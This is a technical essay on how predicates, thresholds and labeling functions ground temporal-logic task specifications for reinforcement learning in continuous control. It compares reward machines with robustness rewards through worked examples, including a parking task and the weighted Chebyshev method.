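# Predicates, thresholds and labeling functions in temporal-logic tasks for continuous control

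## How a continuous state becomes true or false

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things unfold over time, such as that something eventually happens, always holds, or holds until something else happens. Engineers have long used it to verify software and hardware, and over roughly the last decade roboticists have also used it to specify tasks for controllers that learn by trial and error. Its formulas combine basic statements that are either true or false, such as "the arm is at the goal". But a robot's state is a list of real numbers (joint angles, velocities, positions), so someone has to choose a function of the state to measure each property and a threshold at which the property counts as true. For some methods, the units of measurement also matter. Researchers adopted logic partly to avoid hand-tuning rewards, and they disagree about how much of that tuning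 these choices bring back.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, here the robot's controller, observes the state s at each time step and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy, usually a neural network, maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent does not know the reward function in advance, but someone has to program it, even for a robot in the real world, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines*.

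A common way to program it is a weighted sum. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, give a typical case for a simulated three-joint arm that must reach a goal and avoid two obstacles:

reward = −c₁ · (distance to goal) + c₂ · (distance to obstacle 1 + distance to obstacle 2)

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ weight the requirements against each other. The task does not determine their values, but the behavior depends on them. Suppose the tip of the arm could move freely in an open plane. At a large distance D from the whole scene, all three distances are close to D, and the reward is close to (2c₂ − c₁)D. If c₂ is more than half of c₁, the best policy is to move away from everything, including the goal. If c₂ is much smaller, a shortcut through an obstacle may give a higher reward than going around it. The total reward also doesn't show whether the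 arm completed the task, because a good score on one term can offset a bad score on another.

Li and colleagues described the "semantic ambiguity" of such rewards. In simulation, they searched a grid of coefficients and kept the best result. They considered an exhaustive search infeasible on a physical robot, a Baxter arm learning to put bread in a toaster, so they tuned three coefficients by hand. They noted that if the coefficient on reaching the slot were much higher than the others, the reward would put little emphasis on opening the gripper at the right time or on avoiding the toaster.

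### Formulas over time

A logical specification of the arm's task combines atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each moment, using "not", "and", "or" and a few temporal operators, with no coefficients. "Eventually p" is true of a trajectory if p is true at some moment in it, and "always p" if p is true at every moment. "p until q" is true if q becomes true at some moment and p holds at every moment before that. Li and colleagues wrote the arm's task as "eventually always at the goal, and always outside both obstacles". They needed "eventually always" because "eventually at the goal" alone would accept an arm that passed through the goal and kept going.

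Under Boolean semantics, a trajectory either satisfies a temporal-logic formula or does not. Several temporal logics share these semantics. Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals with infinite sequences, and its variant for finite traces, LTLf, suits training episodes that end. Signal temporal logic (STL) puts a time window on each temporal operator, as in "within 10 seconds". Li and colleagues left these windows out of their truncated linear temporal logic, which works on finite trajectories. They argued that a designer who had to give a time limit for every subtask might set one that the hardware cannot meet.

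### Predicates, thresholds and labels

The formula says nothing yet about what "at the goal" means for a list of real numbers. Fixing that meaning in terms of measured state is called grounding. The usual tool is a predicate, an atomic proposition written as an inequality on the state:

f(s) < c

Here f is the predicate function, which maps the state to a real number, and c is the threshold at which the predicate changes from false to true. In the arm task, f is the distance from the tip to the goal and c is 0.2. Some works include the threshold in the function. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2013) uses the form y(x) ≥ 0 for every predicate, so "X is at least 300" becomes X − 300 ≥ 0.

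A labeling function collects the answers. If AP is the set of atomic propositions and S the set of states, the labeling function is a map

L : S → 2^AP

where 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP, and L(s) is the set of propositions that are true in state s. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define the same link from the other end. They assign to each proposition the region of states where it holds, and the label of a state is then the list of regions that contain it. For a predicate, that region is the set of all s with f(s) < c, and the threshold fixes its edge.

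In *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi and Soudjani (2020) used the specification "eventually a, and always c₁ and c₂" for a cart with a pole balanced on it. Proposition a holds when the cart's position is between 0.4 and 1 meter, c₁ when it is between −1 and 1, and c₂ when the pole leans no more than 12 degrees either way. The state has four real coordinates, but three propositions give at most eight labels, and only six can occur because a implies c₁. With the pole upright, a cart at −0.99 m and a cart at 0.39 m have the same label, {c₁, c₂}, while a cart at 0.41 m has the label {a, c₁, c₂}. Kazemi and Soudjani remark that, strictly speaking, a motion satisfies a formula under a particular labeling function L, since changing L can change whether the same motion satisfies the formula.

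In most of this literature a person writes L by hand, although *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) treats it as unknown and infers it from data. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work treats the labeling function as a black box, which makes errors likely and the formulas harder to interpret. They describe a warehouse robot that must come within a radius r of an object, confirm its ID and check that its weight is below 10. A programmer would ordinarily write an encoder for each condition. Olivieri and colleagues instead put the inequalities in the formula and let a general-purpose solver evaluate them. This makes the numbers visible, though the user still has to supply r and the 10.

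### From labels to reward

One way to turn a formula into a reward uses only the labels, but such a reward can depend on the past, which the standard model does not allow. Suppose a car must visit point A and then point B. Halfway between them, the right action depends on whether the car has already visited A, which cannot be determined from its position.

The remedy is a finite automaton, a device with a handful of internal states that moves from one to another as labels arrive. For the car, three states are enough: "nothing visited", "A visited" and "done". A reward machine, the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced, is an automaton that also pays out reward. A designer can draw one directly, and standard software can translate an LTLf formula into an automaton that plays the same part. Each time step then goes as follows, with q for the machine's internal state and δ for its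 transition rule:

1. The agent in state s takes action a, and the environment moves to s′.
2. The labeling function gives the set of propositions that are now true. Toro Icarte and colleagues let it depend on the whole step, L(s, a, s′), which covers events as well as positions.
3. The machine moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)) and pays the reward attached to that move.
4. The policy receives the pair (s′, q′) and picks the next action.

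The product of environment and automaton is the set of all pairs (s, q), where s is an environment state and q is an automaton state. In the product, the reward no longer depends on earlier history, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies, and a policy earns the same expected return as in the original problem. If the state space is continuous, the product contains one copy of it for each automaton state. The agent moves from one copy to another when it enters a region where a label changes q, and the thresholds set how wide these regions are.

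The reward machine can base rewards only on what the labels record, apart from any term that the designer adds by hand. For example, no transition can depend on touching an obstacle unless a proposition represents that contact. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) formally requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine reward and termination.

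Kazemi and Soudjani added an absorbing state to the product, which the process enters with a small probability whenever it passes through an accepting state, and gave a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Maximizing that reward approximates maximizing the probability that the formula holds. The reward has no weights to tune, but it doesn't measure progress. In the cart task, the target region begins at 0.4 m, yet a cart at 0.39 m gets no more reward than one at −0.99 m. Training directly on this task did not converge within 24 hours. They then widened the target region to begin at −1 m, moved its start to 0.01 m and finally to the true 0.4 m, and had a policy in 44 minutes.

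Reward machines can still involve weights. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave a reward of 1000 for each completed lap between two points and subtracted a small penalty at every step for large joint forces. They used labels to detect the laps, but the size of the penalty relative to the lap reward is a weight like those in a conventional reward function.

### From margins to reward

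The other approach keeps the margin by which a predicate holds or fails, which a true-or-false label discards. Fainekos and Pappas motivate it with two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". Boolean semantics assigns both the same value, true, even though one satisfies the rule comfortably and a little noise is enough to make the other violate it.

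For a predicate f(s) < c, the margin is c − f(s), the amount by which the state meets the predicate (positive) or misses it (negative). The robustness of a whole formula is a single number computed from these margins, with minimum replacing "and" and maximum replacing "or". *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats the temporal operators as conjunctions and disjunctions along the time axis, so "always" becomes a minimum over the sampled moments and "eventually" becomes a maximum. The table gives both sets of rules, with ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of formula φ from step t onward.

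| Formula | Boolean semantics: true at step t when | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| f(s) < c | f(sₜ) < c | c − f(sₜ) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | φ or ψ is true at t | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| eventually φ | φ is true at some step t′ ≥ t | max of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ ≥ t |
| always φ | φ is true at every step t′ ≥ t | min of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ ≥ t |
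| φ until ψ | ψ is true at some t′ ≥ t, and φ at every step from t up to but not including t′ | max over t′ ≥ t of: the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′ |

A minimum over no steps counts as plus infinity. Dialects differ slightly, mostly in the time windows and the exact endpoint of "until", but the rules in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still have this min-and-max form.

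In an example trace of two steps, a robot's distance to its target is 0.5 m and then 0.1 m, and its speed is 1.0 m/s and then 1.5 m/s. The predicates are "distance below 0.2" and "speed below 1.8".

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance margin, 0.2 − distance | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Speed margin, 1.8 − speed | 0.8 | 0.3 |

"Eventually distance below 0.2" has robustness max(−0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 and is true. "Always distance below 0.2" has min(−0.3, 0.1) = −0.3 and is false. "Always speed below 1.8" has min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3. Joining the "eventually" on distance to the "always" on speed with "and" gives min(0.1, 0.3) = 0.1. The robustness of "speed below 1.8 until distance below 0.2" is the larger of the values for two candidate moments, step 0 and step 1. Step 0 gives −0.3 because the distance predicate is false there. Step 1 gives 0.1, the smaller of 0.1 (distance at step 1) and 0.8 (speed at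 step 0). The formula therefore has robustness 0.1 and is true.

Positive robustness means the formula is satisfied, and negative robustness means it is violated. Zero robustness does not determine the truth value, because "f below c" and "f at most c" both have zero margin when f equals c, but only the second is true. Li and colleagues used the robustness of a whole trajectory as its reward, in what they believed to be the first use of temporal logic in reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions. Because this value depends on the entire trajectory, the agent receives it only at the end of the episode, whereas a reward machine can give a reward at any step.

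### What the designer chooses

Both routes start from the same formula and the same predicates, but they are sensitive to different choices.

| Choice | Example | Can it change a label? | Can it change robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | position of the gripper, or of the object it holds | yes | yes |
| Distance norm | straight-line distance, or largest coordinate difference | yes | yes |
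| Threshold | 0.2 m | yes | yes |
| Units | meters or centimeters | no, if the threshold changes with them | yes |
| Normalizing range | dividing a margin by 100 | no | yes |
| Sampling interval | 20 readings a second | yes | yes |

The meaning of a proposition depends on which quantity is measured. In Li and colleagues' toaster task, "in the slot" referred to the position and orientation of the end of the arm. The bread was not tracked, so the proposition would have been true even of an empty gripper in the right place. *Overcoming Exploration* (Cai, Aasi and colleagues, 2023) labels a robot's full state by first projecting it onto the workspace, the two- or three-dimensional space in which the robot moves. A robot that crosses the goal region at full speed therefore gets the same label as one that has stopped there.

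The norm used to measure distance can change whether a state near a boundary satisfies a predicate. A point that is off by 0.15 m along each of two axes is 0.21 m from the target in a straight line, so it fails a 0.2 m threshold. Measured by the largest coordinate difference, it is 0.15 m away and passes. Cai and colleagues used straight-line distance for the regions around their waypoints. Kazemi and Soudjani defined their widened regions by the largest coordinate difference, which for a cart and pole means comparing meters with angles.

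A distance threshold above zero is hard to avoid, even in hand-written rewards, because a robot in a continuous space will almost never hit an exact point. Besides the weighted sum, Li and colleagues tested a reward of 5 within 0.2 of the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 everywhere else. This reward has a threshold of 0.2 as well as the weights 5 and −2.

Changing units or normalizing changes the margins but not the labels. A distance of 0.1 m against a threshold of 0.2 m gives a margin of 0.1, or 10 if both are measured in centimeters. A margin's scale is the factor it is multiplied by, through units or by choice, before it is compared with the others. Normalization means dividing margins by chosen ranges, or passing them through a bounded function, to make them comparable. In the toaster task, the gripper opening ranged from 0 to 100, while the other predicates concerned positions in space.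 Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper margins by hand so that all parts of the formula would count equally in learning.

Even without a change of units, the same region can have different margins. "Distance below 0.2" and "squared distance below 0.04" are true in exactly the same states, but at a distance of 0.1 m the first has a margin of 0.1 and the second a margin of 0.03. Bartocci and colleagues therefore call the choice of predicate function "an integral part" of the formula. Fainekos and Pappas define the margin more strictly, as the distance from the current state to the edge of the region under a stated metric, which the designer still has to choose. Robustness then has a physical meaning, because any other signal that always stays closer to the original than the robustness value also satisfies the formula.

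The sampling interval determines which moments count. A robot that reads its sensors 20 times a second and moves at 1 m/s covers 5 cm between readings, and could clip the corner of an obstacle without any reading showing it. *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos, 2007) shows that a check on the samples carries over to the continuous motion if the samples satisfy the formula robustly and the signal does not change too fast between them. For an "always stay clear" requirement, a robot with a top speed of 1.8 m/s and 20 readings a second moves at most 0.09 m between readings, so a clearance of 0.1 m at every reading rules out a collision in between. The interval also determines what the operator "next" means, because "next" refers to the following time step. Cai and colleagues drop it as meaningless in continuous spaces, but Li and colleagues kept it for the toaster task, where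 it meant a twentieth of a second later.

### A running example

A small example makes it possible to compare these choices by hand. A robot starts 0.5 m from a target and has a fixed time to approach it. The only decision is a number u between 0 and 1 that sets how hard it drives. Over the whole run, its closest distance to the target and its top speed are

d = 0.5(1 − u) meters  and  v = 2u meters per second.

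The task is "eventually d below 0.2, and always v below 1.8", where d is distance and v is speed. The closest distance and the top speed in a run are enough to determine both whether the run satisfies the task and how robustly. The distance is below 0.2 at some moment exactly when the closest distance is below 0.2, and the speed is always below 1.8 exactly when the top speed is below 1.8. For robustness, the maximum distance margin over time is 0.2 minus the closest distance, and the minimum speed margin is 1.8 minus the top speed.

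In terms of u, the distance requirement is 0.5(1 − u) < 0.2, which simplifies to u > 0.6. The speed requirement is 2u < 1.8, which simplifies to u < 0.9. The task therefore holds exactly when 0.6 < u < 0.9.

| u | d (m) | v (m/s) | Distance margin, 0.5u − 0.3 | Speed margin, 1.8 − 2u | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.8 | fails, never close enough |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.3 | holds |
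| 0.95 | 0.025 | 1.9 | 0.175 | −0.1 | fails, too fast |

A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 to any run that satisfies the task rewards every u between 0.6 and 0.9 equally. Robustness assigns each u the smaller of its two margins, one in meters and the other in meters per second.

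## The view that a threshold states the task and is not a weight

One answer to the worry about hidden tuning is that choosing a threshold defines the task, and so is not tuning. Suppose a customer wants a robot to set a part down within 5 cm of a mark. The 5 cm is part of the order. It may come from the size of the slot the part has to fit, and a customer who changes it to 10 cm is ordering a different job. Anyone with a ruler can check whether a run met the requirement, even if a person steered the robot.

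A reward coefficient of 0.3 on speed has none of these properties. A run cannot meet or miss it. Its effect depends on its size relative to the other coefficients, and multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. HighwayEnv, a collection of simulated driving tasks, relies on this fact to rescale most of its rewards to between 0 and 1, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Rewards*. The coefficient's effect also depends on units. If the distance term in the same reward switches from meters to centimeters, distance counts a hundred times as much relative to speed, unless someone divides its coefficient by 100. Kazemi and Soudjani make a related complaint, that there is no unique procedure for building rewards by hand for temporal-logic tasks and that learning from such rewards does not necessarily lead to the best policy.

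### Why labels ignore scale

A short proof supports this view. Suppose a task has several predicates, and let mᵢ(s) be the margin of predicate i in state s. We replace each margin with hᵢ(mᵢ(s)), where hᵢ is any function that keeps positive numbers positive, negative numbers negative, and zero at zero. Each predicate can have a different hᵢ.

1. The truth of a predicate depends only on the sign of its margin. Every predicate therefore keeps its truth value in every state, and L(s) is the same set as before.
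2. Under Boolean semantics, whether a trajectory satisfies the formula depends only on its sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on. That sequence is unchanged, so exactly the same trajectories satisfy the formula.
3. The automaton starts in the same internal state and makes each move on the basis of its current internal state and the new labels. By induction on the time steps, it goes through the same internal states and pays the same rewards.
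4. A policy that reads the environment state and the automaton state receives the same inputs as before, so it produces the same distribution of trajectories. The set of satisfying trajectories is also the same, so its probability is too. This holds for every policy, and therefore the best policy stays the best.

Changing meters to centimeters is the case hᵢ(m) = 100m. In the running example, the distance requirement becomes 50(1 − u) < 20, which still simplifies to u > 0.6. Squaring the distance and the threshold is another case. With m = 0.2 − d, the new margin 0.04 − d² equals m(0.4 − m), which has the same sign as m because m is never above 0.2.

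The function and the threshold have to change together. If a programmer switches the distance to centimeters and leaves the threshold at 0.2, the robot has to come within 0.2 cm. That requires u > 0.996, and no such u keeps the speed below its limit. Adding or subtracting a constant can also change the margin's sign. Subtracting 0.05 from the distance margin lowers the threshold to 0.15 m, so runs with u between 0.6 and 0.7 no longer satisfy the task.

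The proof concerns the margin of a whole predicate, so it does not apply when a predicate function adds several quantities and someone rescales only one of them. It also assumes that the policy's inputs stay the same. If the change of units also alters the inputs to the neural network, training may go differently even though the task is the same.

### Satisfaction probability as the objective

Many automaton-based methods take the probability of satisfying the formula as their objective. For a policy π and a formula φ, this is

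P^π(φ) = the probability, when π controls the system, that L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), … satisfies φ.

By the proof, rescaling the margins does not change the satisfaction probability. This probability also has a meaning outside training, since a value of 0.95 means that about 95 runs in 100 do what the formula requires. For the cart and pole, Kazemi and Soudjani learned a lower bound of 0.9526 on the satisfaction probability. They then examined 50,000 trajectories under the learned policy. All of them reached the target region, but 515 (1.03%) left the allowed range of position or angle. Applying a standard statistical inequality to these counts shows, with very high confidence, that the policy's true satisfaction probability is at least 0.975. Doing the same kind of count for a weighted sum would require first deciding what total counts as success.

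The reward for such an objective can be simple. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, consider tasks such as visiting several places again and again. The automaton has a set of accepting states for each thing that must keep happening. The agent earns a fixed positive reward for entering one of these sets, and nothing for returning to that set until it has visited all the others. They show that maximizing the accumulated reward maximizes the probability of satisfying the task, and that their algorithm reaches this maximum in the limit. The reward can be any positive number.

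These guarantees assume correct labels. Hasanbeig and colleagues allow labels to be random, as with a door that is open on some visits and closed on others, and the agent doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. But they assume that the number of states is finite and that the agent correctly observes its current state and that state's labels at every step.

Kazemi and Soudjani allow continuous states and take the labeling function as given. They require it to be measurable, so the states sharing a label must form a set with a well-defined probability. Any inequality on a continuous function of the state meets this requirement. They also need a condition on the system, because reaching their absorbing state only approximates the true objective. Each visit to an accepting state sends the process to the absorbing state with probability 1 − ζ, where they set ζ to 0.999. A run that keeps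 visiting accepting states forever is certain to be absorbed eventually. A run that eventually stops visiting them fails, but it may be absorbed first. The error this causes in the best achievable probability is at most (1 − ζ) times the largest expected number of visits in failing runs. If that number were 10, the error would be at most 0.01. Kazemi and Soudjani assume that the number is bounded, and they construct a system with infinitely many states in which it isn't.

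Cai and colleagues assume that at least one policy can reach the regions of interest without hitting an obstacle. Whether such an assumption holds can depend on the thresholds. In the running example, lowering the speed limit from 1.8 to 1.2 m/s leaves only u < 0.6, and the robot then never gets close enough.

None of these conditions requires the labels to mean what the designer intended. A policy can satisfy a formula with probability 1 under a labeling function that measures the wrong thing, and every theorem above still applies.

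### Writing the inequalities into the formula

Such a mismatch is hard to notice when the labeling function is a black box, an objection Olivieri and colleagues raise against most earlier work. They add that black-box labels make it harder to carry a specification over to a new task. They make an exception for the work of Li and colleagues, whose predicates have the explicit form f(s) < c, but point out that this form is fixed in advance.

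Their alternative is linear temporal logic modulo theories over finite traces, or LTLfMT. A theory here is a set of symbols with a fixed interpretation, such as +, × and < on the real numbers. The formula can contain any statement the theory can express in place of a bare name such as "at A". A theory of databases would allow statements about stored records.

The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues therefore drop the operators that compare a variable's present value with its next one, and argue that rewards do not need them. In the remaining fragment, any undecidability comes from the theory itself, and real arithmetic is decidable. Their procedure is as follows:

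1. The user writes the formula as a string and gives values to the named constants in it.
2. Software replaces each distinct inequality with a letter, which leaves an ordinary LTLf formula.
3. A standard tool translates that formula into an automaton.
4. At every time step, a solver evaluates the original inequalities in the current state, and the automaton moves according to the results.

For a car that must stay within a strip, reach point A and then reach point B, the formula is

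always (x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max), and eventually [(x − x_A)² + (y − y_A)² < r_A², and from then on eventually (x − x_B)² + (y − y_B)² < r_B²].

The radii r_A and r_B are thresholds on straight-line distance.

Olivieri and colleagues ran experiments on four tasks in the parking environment from HighwayEnv, where the agent controls the throttle and steering of a car in an empty lot.

| Task | What the car must do | Tolerances |
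|---|---|---|
| task_1 | pass checkpoint A, then reach a goal position | 0.03 for both |
| task_2 | pass checkpoints A and B in either order, then reach the goal | 0.03 for all three |
| parking_1 | pass A, then park in a given spot | 0.03 for A, 0.0144 for "parked" |
| parking_2 | pass A and B in either order, then park | 0.03 for A and B, 0.0144 for "parked" |

The agent gets a reward only for completing the formula, so it may go a long time without seeing any (a problem that tighter thresholds make worse). The experiments compare four ways of training on such a reward, all with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions:

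- plain DDPG on the product of environment and automaton;
- CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines), which copies each real step once for every automaton state and works out the reward the agent would have received there;
- HER (hindsight experience replay), which stores an extra copy of a run with the state the car actually reached in place of the goal, so that a failed run still provides an example of success;
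- CRM-HER, which applies HER to the real runs and to the copies that CRM makes.

HER requires the numbers that describe the goal to be identified, and here the formula's named constants identify them. HER can change the constants for the goal's coordinates and orientation, while the tolerances and checkpoints stay fixed.

Olivieri and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times and measured how often the car reached the goal within the time limit. Plain DDPG lagged behind in most tasks and failed completely in both parking tasks. CRM matched the best methods on task_1 and task_2 but fell behind on parking_1, where the goal is hard to find. HER alone gave mixed results. CRM-HER was the best or close to the best on every car task. They report that it was the only method to learn a successful policy on parking_2, but this is inconsistent with their listing parking_2 among the tasks where HER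 did well. They also ran three tasks with a simulated two-joint arm. No method was best on all three, but CRM-HER did at least about as well as the others and learned faster on two.

All four methods used the same formulas and the same solver. The experiments therefore show that a learner can make good use of constants the formula exposes. They do not compare the solver with hand-written labeling functions or measure how many mistakes people make with either. Training also still involved manual tuning. For parking_2, Olivieri and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 1024 so that the algorithms could learn a meaningful policy.

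The claim to remove manual encoding is true of the code, but the user still chooses Euclidean distance and a radius of 0.03. The solver also saves little work on these tasks, because once x and y have values, checking an inequality takes one line of arithmetic in any programming language. The main benefit is that the arithmetic is now in the specification, where other people can read it.

### A car that counts as parked

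A label can be true without the result that the designer wanted. Li and colleagues' toaster task, where "in the slot" could be true of an empty gripper, is one example. The parking tasks contain another, and because the inequality is in the formula, it is possible to work out how far the label departs from the intention. The predicate for "parked" is

|x − a| + 0.2·|y − b| + 0.02·|α − c| + 0.02·|β − d| < 0.0144,

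where x and y give the car's position, α and β its orientation, and a, b, c and d the desired values. The left-hand side is a weighted sum. It combines position errors with orientation errors, and its coefficients determine how much of one the car can trade for the other.

These coefficients resemble those of a conventional reward. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.parking_env*, the reward for parking is minus the square root of a weighted sum of the same four errors, with coefficients 1, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.02. The car succeeds when this reward is above −0.12, so the sum must be below 0.12², or 0.0144. The "parked" predicate has the same form and threshold, with 0.2 in place of 0.3.

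The numbers are easier to judge in meters. The Farama Foundation's observation code divides x and y positions by 100 by default. Olivieri and colleagues placed the goal at (0.18, 0.14), which is the center of a parking spot at that scale, so they presumably kept the default. A tolerance of 0.03 then means 3 m. The spots are 4 m wide and 8 m long, with y running along their length, and the car is 2 m wide and 5 m long. The table applies the predicate to four cars, each with only the error described.

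| Car | Weighted sum with 0.2 | "Parked" in the formula? | Success with the benchmark's 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m short of the center, wholly outside the spot | 0.0140 | yes | no |
| 1.5 m to one side, half a meter over the line | 0.0150 | no | no |
| centered, but 30 degrees askew | 0.0127 | yes | yes |
| centered and straight, but moving at 5 m/s | 0 | yes | yes |

A car that has not yet entered the spot can count as parked, while a car half a meter over the line does not. In the first row, the coefficient on y alone determines the result. Speed has no effect in any row because the formula omits it and the benchmark gives it a coefficient of 0, although the benchmark's documentation describes a goal state with zero velocity. Training also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so return is higher the earlier the predicate becomes true, and driving further in does not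 increase it. The calculation shows only that the label would allow trained cars to stop short, and Olivieri and colleagues do not report that theirs did.

This example counts against a simple version of the view. A threshold in meters on a single distance may state part of the task, but 0.0144 is a threshold on a sum of distance and orientation terms, so it can't be checked by measuring a length. Rescaling the whole margin still changes no label, as the proof shows, but changing the 0.2 inside the sum does, so that coefficient acts much like a weight in a reward.

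A defender of the view can reply that the fault was easy to find and is easy to fix. The mixture can become four separate requirements: at most 1 m off sideways, at most 1.5 m off lengthwise, heading within a few degrees, and speed close to zero. The dimensions of the spot and the car determine the first two numbers, since a straight car has 1 m to spare on each side and 1.5 m at each end. This removes the coefficients and gives each requirement a physical unit again. In LTLfMT, the fix changes one line of the formula, and the automaton can stay the same. If the labeling function were written in code, someone would first have to find the program and work out what it computes.

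Printed inequalities also let readers catch smaller errors. Olivieri and colleagues define α as the sine of the car's heading and β as its cosine, and set the desired values to 0 and 1. Taken literally, these definitions describe a car parked across the spot. HighwayEnv lists the cosine first, and in that order the same values describe a car pointing into the spot, so the error is probably in the written definition and not the experiment.

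The reply depends on someone checking the thresholds and having the information needed to do so. The formula contains 0.03 and 0.0144, but the factor of 100 that turns them into meters is in the environment's code. Whether people choose and check such numbers well in practice is a separate, empirical question. The reply is also weaker for properties that can't be written as a short inequality, such as whether a towel is neatly folded. The predicate function for such a property would probably be a trained image classifier. A formula could show the condition "classifier score above 0.5", but the classifier would be as hard to inspect as any hand-coded labeling function.

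## The view that the scales of predicates act as weights

The proof that labels do not depend on scale uses only the signs of the margins. It does not apply to a robustness reward, which also depends on their sizes. The objection to such rewards is that the scale of each margin acts as a weight, even if nobody specified it as one.

In the running example, robustness is the smaller of the distance margin, 0.5u − 0.3, and the speed margin, 1.8 − 2u. The first rises with u and the second falls, so robustness is greatest where they are equal, at u = 0.84. The robot then comes within 8 cm of the target and reaches 1.68 m/s. If the programmer records distance in centimeters and changes the threshold to 20, the distance margin becomes 50u − 30, and the margins are equal at u ≈ 0.61. The robot now comes within 19.4 cm of the target and reaches 1.22 m/s.

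Both runs satisfy the task. Robustness is sound, meaning that a positive value implies satisfaction, and this is true in any units. But every u between 0.6 and 0.9 has positive robustness, and soundness doesn't determine which of them has the most. That depends on k, the scale of the distance margin divided by the scale of the speed margin:

best u = (1.8 + 0.3k) / (2 + 0.5k)

| Units | k | Best u | Closest distance | Top speed |
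|---|---|---|---|---|
| meters, kilometers per hour | 0.28 | 0.88 | 6.0 cm | 1.76 m/s |
| meters, meters per second | 1 | 0.84 | 8.0 cm | 1.68 m/s |
| centimeters, meters per second | 100 | 0.61 | 19.4 cm | 1.22 m/s |
| millimeters, meters per second | 1000 | 0.60 | 19.9 cm | 1.20 m/s |

Every u strictly between 0.6 and 0.9 is best for some k. For example, the midpoint, 0.75, is best when k = 4. A designer who prefers a close approach over a gentle one can therefore get it by changing k, just as they could by changing a coefficient.

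### The weighted Chebyshev method

This way of combining requirements is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. In multi-objective optimization, which deals with several costs at once, a choice is Pareto optimal if no alternative lowers one cost without raising another. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative lowers every cost. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) describes the weighted Chebyshev method for finding such choices. The user picks a reference value zᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ for each cost fᵢ, and the method minimizes the largest λᵢ·|fᵢ − zᵢ|.

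Maximizing the robustness of a conjunction is the same problem:

1. Let the requirements be fᵢ < cᵢ, and let kᵢ be the scale of margin i. The robustness of the conjunction is the smallest of the numbers kᵢ(cᵢ − fᵢ).
2. Choose a number M larger than any scaled margin that a run can reach, and set zᵢ = cᵢ − M/kᵢ. Then kᵢ(fᵢ − zᵢ) = M − kᵢ(cᵢ − fᵢ), which is always positive, so the absolute value has no effect.
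3. The largest of these numbers is M minus the smallest scaled margin. Minimizing it therefore maximizes robustness, and the Chebyshev weight λᵢ is the scale kᵢ.

A requirement here can be a whole subformula, such as "always v below 1.8", if all its predicates share a scale. Multiplying all its margins by a positive number multiplies its robustness by the same number.

Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, describes a related approach that is even closer to robustness because it uses the user's goals directly as reference levels. The method looks for outcomes uniformly close to the goals if they are out of reach, and for outcomes uniformly better than the goals if they can be exceeded. Wierzbicki calls this "coming close or better" and notes that weighting coefficients can modify what "uniformly" means. In a robustness reward, the thresholds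 serve as the goals and the scales serve as the weighting coefficients.

As with ordinary weights, only the ratios of the scales matter. Multiplying every margin by 100 multiplies the robustness of every run by 100 and leaves the order of the runs unchanged, so a conjunction of n separately scaled requirements has n − 1 free ratios. The overall scale also has no effect on relative entropy policy search (REPS), the learning algorithm that Li and colleagues used. REPS weights each sampled trajectory in proportion to exp(reward/η) and computes η from the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies η by 100 and leaves the trajectory weights unchanged. The overall scale would matter if the designer added another term to the reward, such as a penalty on energy use.

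Emmerich and Deutz call a method "a priori" if someone states the weights before the optimization, as opposed to methods that compute a range of trade-offs and let the user pick afterwards. Training once on a robustness reward is an a priori method in this sense. If nobody has thought about the scales, the units in the robot's software determine the weights.

### Which trade-offs the scales can select

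Changing the ratios of the scales can make a wide range of behavior optimal. Any weakly Pareto-optimal run whose margins are all positive has the highest robustness when each scale is 1 divided by that run's corresponding margin. All its scaled margins then equal 1. A run with higher robustness would need every scaled margin to be above 1, so it would improve every margin at once, which weak Pareto optimality rules out.

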